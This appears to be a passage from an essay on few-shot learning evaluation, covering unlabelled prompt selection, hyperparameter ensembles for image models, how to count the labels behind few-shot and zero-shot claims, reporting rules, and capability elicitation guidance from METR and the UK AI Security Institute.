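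Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned T0 with 32 labelled examples per task. When they trained on 16 and kept 16 for validation, choosing the prompt on the validation examples raised the average score from 63.9 to 65.3, compared with 64.8 when they chose it with provisional labels. When they trained on all 32 and used provisional labels to decide which version of the trained model to keep, the average prompt scored 66.3, and choosing a prompt added only 0.1 points. The unlabelled text was useful mainly because it freed labelled examples for training. The researchers set the learning rates using validation results, so these fine-tuning results are also not entirely free of tuning.

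Several groups have proposed other ways of choosing prompts without labels. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared them on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. They found that most of the methods approximate parts of one quantity, the mutual information between the texts and the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{MI}(t)=H\Big(\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}p(\cdot\mid x,t)\Big)-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,t)\big)$$

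Here $X$ is the set of unlabelled texts, $p(\cdot\mid x,t)$ is the model's probability for each label given text $x$ and prompt $t$, and $H$ is entropy, which is larger when probabilities are more evenly spread. The score is high when the model puts most of the probability on one label for each text, and that label varies between texts.

Suppose a task has two labels, "yes" and "no". If a prompt leads the model to answer "yes" with probability 0.99 to every text, its mutual information is zero, because the answers carry no information about the texts. If a prompt leads the model to answer "yes" with probability 0.9 for half the texts and "no" with probability 0.9 for the other half, its mutual information is 0.37, using natural logarithms. Mutual information is calculated without the correct labels, so the score would be the same whether the prompt separated the texts correctly or reversed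 them.

| Method | F1 of chosen prompts | F1 of best prompt | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 59.7 | 68.0 | 87.8% |
| New combination of methods | 64.5 | 68.0 | 95.0% |
| Mutual information with calibration | 67.6 | 69.8 | 96.9% |

The best existing method picks the prompt whose answers are spread most evenly over the labels. Calibration corrects an overall bias towards one label by dividing each label's probability by its average over all the texts. It improved the results of the best prompt too.

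These percentages are the chosen prompt's score divided by the best prompt's. The lower figures from the LAMA experiment, 20 to 40%, aren't comparable, because Perez and colleagues measured how much of the distance from the average prompt to the best one a method covered. If the average F1 were 55, for example, the best existing method would have covered 36% of that distance and the new combination 73%. In points, the existing method fell 8.3 short of the best prompt and the calibrated one 2.2 short. CV and MDL fell 5 to 7 points short on LAMA, which is a different kind of task.

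No method was best on every dataset, and two did worse than the average prompt. Yang and colleagues developed and scored their improvements on the same datasets, although the pattern was similar across ten models. They also left out datasets with very uneven labels. A method that favours evenly spread answers would do poorly on a task like RAFT's screening of papers, where nearly all the labelled examples belonged to one class.

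Label-free selection comes closer than the other replies about language models to solving the problem that Perez and colleagues described. It needs a set of candidate prompts that mostly work, many unlabelled texts and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The evidence comes from classification and multiple-choice tasks, so it does not show that these methods would find good prompts for recalling facts, where the model chooses among thousands of possible answers.

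### Image models

Researchers who adapt image models to new tasks face the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FEWTRANS, a benchmark of ten image datasets with at most ten labelled training images per class. The best settings changed even between tasks from the same dataset. Across ten tasks drawn from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, the best learning rate for the main part of the model varied by a factor of 25.

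Cross-validation was unreliable here too, especially with few images. With one image per class, there is nothing to split. With a few more, each held-out part is tiny, and the model trains on fewer images than the final model will, so a different setting may work best.

Luo and colleagues therefore train one model for each setting in a grid and average the models' scores for each class, a method they call a hyperparameter ensemble. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy with one labelled image per class, averaged over 50 tasks from each dataset. Aircraft is a dataset of aeroplane types.

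| | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of nine single settings | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Average of nine single settings | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Best of nine single settings | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| Ensemble over learning rates and training lengths | 70.7 | 63.3 |

On EuroSAT the ensemble came within 0.3 points of the best setting, although three of the nine settings scored below 46%. On Aircraft it beat all the individual settings. Like PET, the ensemble avoids selection by combining the candidates. It also relies, as PET does, on extra labels that are easy to overlook, because Luo and colleagues centred the grid on settings that had worked on a separate labelled dataset. The result changed little when they made the grid wider or narrower. Once trained, the ensemble takes more computation than PET, since every model in it must process each new image, while PET produces a single classifier.

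Under this rule, many specialised methods lost most of their apparent advantage. With one widely used image model, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 81.0% across the ten datasets, while the seven specialised methods that Luo and colleagues tested scored between 81.2% and 82.3%.

CV can still work when the choice is simple. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a common space. Many methods for adapting these models describe each class by a blend of two points in that space:

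$$p_c(\lambda)=\lambda\,\hat{\mu}_c+(1-\lambda)\,t_c$$

The first point, $\hat{\mu}_c$, is the average of the labelled images of class $c$, and $t_c$ represents the class's written description. The ratio $\lambda$ sets how much weight the images get. Researchers have usually tuned $\lambda$ on extra labelled images, sometimes on the test set itself.

Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out CV, using only the few labelled images. Across ten datasets and five models, accuracy was within 0.9 points of that achieved with the best ratio on the test set. This probably worked, when choosing prompts for GPT-3 did not, because only one number has to be chosen and because "few-shot" here means a few images per class. With four images for each of the 101 classes in Food-101, a dataset of dishes, CV has 404 predictions to check, whereas Perez and colleagues had five.

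The criterion for choosing the ratio also mattered. Minimising the error in estimating each class's average image gave a ratio that was 8.5 points less accurate than the best one. The formula put almost all the weight on the images because it counted a general difference between image and text representations as error in the descriptions. That difference is much the same for every class, so it has little effect on which class is predicted.

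Choosing a different kind of classifier helped more than choosing the ratio well. Li and colleagues also tested CLAP and LP++, which train a linear classifier on the model's image representations and need no validation set. LP++, for instance, calculates its learning rates from the training data. On average, CLAP scored 1.9 points higher than the blend with the best possible ratio, and LP++ scored 1.5 points higher. A user who had set the ratio by CV could therefore gain at most about 0.9 points from the best possible ratio, but nearly three by switching to CLAP.

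## What a few-shot score should count

PET and the hyperparameter ensemble for image models both relied on labels from other datasets. Perez and colleagues proposed counting every label that informed a decision, a rule that is clear in some cases and hard to apply in others.

### The labels behind a "zero-shot" score

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. Its developers reported high accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, as a zero-shot result, which normally means that a method has used no labelled examples of the task. Perez and colleagues noticed from CLIP's published code that the developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. They add that CLIP's developers attributed a gain of about 5 points to tuning the prompts alone.

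These labels clearly count. The score may still be accurate, because with so many images the luck in choosing between two prompts amounts to a few hundredths of a point. CLIP with the tuned prompts does perform that well on ImageNet. But the score is a misleading forecast of how well CLIP would do for someone with new classes and no labelled pictures. The five-point gain is only a rough guide to the error in that forecast, because part of the gain may carry over to other photographs, and tuning the class names may have added more.

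People can also supply labels without writing them down. The developers of GPT-2 tried several prompts and judged the results by eye. Perez and colleagues count this as human supervision, because a person who reads the outputs and keeps the prompt that gave better ones is in effect labelling them.

### Experience, borrowed settings and trial and error

Someone who writes a single prompt for a new task and never tests it has used no labels from that task. Their sense of what works comes from earlier tasks, but every user brings some such experience, so the score is a fair estimate of what a user with a similar background would get. It would therefore make little sense to add the labels from those earlier tasks to the total.

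Several papers, including PET's, described their hyperparameters as educated guesses. Perez and colleagues reply that the algorithms themselves are "quite sophisticated", and that it is unclear how anyone designed them without looking at validation scores. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they offer no evidence of how many labels each group used.

Settings borrowed from earlier work are easier to judge. If one group tunes a learning rate on SuperGLUE's validation examples and another uses it to test a new method on SuperGLUE, the new method has benefited from those examples. If the learning rate was instead tuned on other datasets, the result counts as multi-distribution few-shot learning.

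In their ADAPET experiment, Perez and colleagues selected settings with CV and MDL, but they took the 16 candidate combinations from ADAPET's developers. Those combinations limited training to between 250 and 1,000 steps. If the developers used validation scores to narrow the range, a random pick from it would be better than a newcomer's guess, and the experiment would understate how much tuning helped.

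The hardest case is a design refined by trial and error. Suppose researchers try ten training objectives over a year, always on the same validation set, and publish the one that worked. Under the rule, they should count the whole set, and perhaps also the labels behind other groups' published failures. Nobody keeps a record of all these labels, so the total can't be calculated.

The number of labels is also a poor measure of how much the method has learned from them. Choosing one of 16 settings gives the method at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information, whether the researcher used 100 validation examples or 10,000. Training on the same examples can give it far more. The number of labels is easier to defend as a measure of labeling effort, because someone with a new task would have to label that many examples to repeat the choice.

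On that reading, a search over prompts for one task counts in full, since the next task will need its own search. A general design counts for less, because later users can apply it without repeating the work of developing it. But the design may work better on the benchmark its inventors used to develop it than on other tasks, and only a test on tasks they had not used can show whether it does.

### Four reporting rules

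Perez and colleagues end their paper with four rules for research on true few-shot learning.

1. **Report every prompt and hyperparameter considered, and how the choice was made.** A score from the best of 50 prompts needs a different reading from a score with the only prompt anyone tried.
2. **Include validation examples in the number of examples used.** Readers can then compare the method fairly with ordinary supervised learning.
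3. **Once the method is settled, go straight to the test, and report how many test evaluations took place.** Ideally there is just one. A researcher who first sees a disappointing validation score will be tempted to change the method. Validation examples remain available afterwards for ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributed.
4. **Do not reuse hyperparameters that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark.** The researcher should choose them again from the few examples provided, because a person with a new task has no earlier papers on it to copy from.

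A researcher who follows the fourth rule may be choosing settings almost at random, because with 32 examples, CV and MDL chose ADAPET's settings no better than chance. A practitioner would be more likely to copy settings that had worked on other tasks. Perez and colleagues don't object to that, or to using unlabelled text or related datasets. They consider such assumptions more promising than true few-shot learning, as long as researchers state them.

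Readers cannot tell from a paper whether its authors followed the rules. Perez and colleagues therefore suggest that future benchmarks release only a few labelled examples and keep a large test set private, as RAFT later did by hiding its test labels. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has begun a broader programme to keep test data out of models' training. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, and NIST runs models on them in a closed environment. The programme started with three tests and results from one model.

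The number of attempts also matters, because researchers who submit 20 versions and publish the best one have used the test set for selection, even if it is private.

### T0 and HELM

T0's developers adopted part of this advice within months. They had collected an average of nearly 12 prompts per dataset from 36 contributors. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports the median accuracy across all of a dataset's prompts, and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores). It does not choose prompts by validation score, citing Perez and colleagues' objection that this leaks information from the evaluation data.

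The median suits a user who picks one of these prompts without testing it, since half of the prompts do at least that well. The interquartile range is less useful to someone worried about a bad choice, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the prompts.

The developers also chose the saved version of T0 with the highest validation score on the datasets used for training. They argued that this was still "true zero-shot" because no examples came from the test tasks. Perez and colleagues would classify it as multi-distribution learning because the choice relied on other tasks' labels. The difference is mostly in the name, since T0's developers state exactly which data they used.

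*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, cites the paper for a different decision, to use the same demonstrations for every question in a run. HELM's researchers compared 30 models on 16 main kinds of task, usually with five demonstrations in the prompt. OpenAI had varied the demonstrations from question to question, but HELM's researchers kept them fixed because a user with only five labelled examples couldn't vary them.

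Fixing the demonstrations reveals how much the result depends on which five examples a user has, without changing the expected score. HELM's researchers repeated each test with three different sets and found large differences on some tasks, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

They also made sure that the demonstrations covered the most common classes, which takes some knowledge of the labels in a larger pool. With four equally common classes, five randomly drawn examples would include all four only 23% of the time. Perez and colleagues had similarly required at least one example per class in their classification tests. A user who can look for an example of each class can ensure the same coverage, but a user who has simply received five examples cannot.

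HELM treats prompts as "user behavior" and does not optimise them. It gives every model the same prompt format, even T0++, a version of T0 designed to work without demonstrations. It acknowledges that some models may do better with other prompts, and recommends that developers state how their models should be evaluated. A low HELM score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that it handles this format badly.

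### Reporting standards in 2026

Public bodies have developed similar rules in parallel, out of a general concern about the reliability of AI evaluations. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union, working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, set out practices for outside evaluators. Evaluators should record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and list the settings they discarded. This is close to Perez and colleagues' first rule. The network also recommends running each question several times, which measures how much a model's answers vary under one prompt but not how much they would vary under another.

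The network built on a US draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST opened for public comment in January 2026. NIST's guidelines are voluntary. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a pre-registration protocol, in which evaluators commit to a method before they see any results. This serves the same purpose as going straight to the test.

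Researchers have also continued to call for scores based on several prompts, as Mizrahi and colleagues did in 2024. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) extends the argument to embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

Published results fall well short of these standards. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They checked for basic details needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In paired reports on the same tests, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the details and the models' developers supplied 0.0%.

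These figures don't measure how often the prompt itself was missing. Even if a prompt were published, readers would learn which one the evaluator finally used but not how many others the evaluator had tried or on which examples.

### Typical performance and best performance

Perez and colleagues wanted to know what a user with a few examples could expect. Other evaluators want to know how well a model can do once someone has found a good way to use it. The data in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) show how far apart the two answers can be. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight demonstrations. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

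| Model | Score with five demonstrations | Best score | Demonstrations at best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 89.8 | 92.2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.1 | 89.7 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 86.6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.5 | 90.7 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74.6 | 87.7 | 0 |

With five demonstrations, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fourth, behind a much smaller model from the same family. With the best number of demonstrations for each model, the 70B model ranks second and the smaller one ranks last. Dwivedi and Soni chose the best scores from results on the same 200 articles, so the gains of two or three points may be luck. The gains of 12 and 13 points are too large to be luck, but they may depend on the particular demonstrations, which Dwivedi and Soni always grouped by class.

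People who test models for dangerous abilities usually want the best score a model can get. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one, so a low score could be falsely reassuring. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools and software, which they call capability elicitation. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist from the UK's AI Security Institute, these techniques can improve performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would.

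For this purpose, it does not matter much that finding the prompt took many labeled examples. One person may need 1,000, but everyone else can copy the prompt. The institute does consider what different attackers could do, since they vary in skill, expertise and computing power.

Testers still need separate examples for the final score, as they would for a few-shot claim. Let $a(t)$ be a model's true accuracy with prompt $t$, and $\hat a(t)$ its measured accuracy on the examples used for tuning. If $\hat t$ is the prompt with the highest measured accuracy, then

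$$a(\hat t)\;\le\;\max_t a(t)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_t \hat a(t)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible sets of tuning examples. The quantity on the right is the expected score if the tester reports the winning prompt's result on the tuning examples. Because of the luck in selection, this is at least as high as the model's true best accuracy with any of the prompts, and usually higher. On new examples, the expected score is $a(\hat t)$, which cannot be higher than the true best. So apart from sampling error, a score on new examples shows that the model can do at least that well.

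How much a score is inflated varies with the length of the search and the number of examples, so inflation would distort comparisons between models and with any fixed danger threshold, even though a tester might accept it as the safer mistake. Too much tuning can also make a model look weaker than it is. In its elicitation guidelines, the independent evaluator METR (2024) treats a much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks as a warning sign. It advises evaluators to then also try a less heavily tuned version, in case overfitting has lowered the test score.

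The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning and scoring on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, then using 70 to 80% of the total for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the final score would rest on 40 to 60 questions and have a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions matters more.

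METR allows one exception that Perez and colleagues' rules would forbid. Evaluators may correct "spurious" failures even on the test tasks, for example when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. They may not correct real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. METR argues that anyone determined to use the model could easily remove a spurious failure, so counting it as a failure would understate the risk.

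The exception gives evaluators a good deal of discretion. METR suggests that a third party review the transcripts of failed attempts, and says that evaluators should not use exclusions or reruns to lower the total score. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses. According to its *autonomy evals guide*, METR used new tasks to measure how much its own elicitation work had improved models, because the old tasks had already influenced the design of its software.
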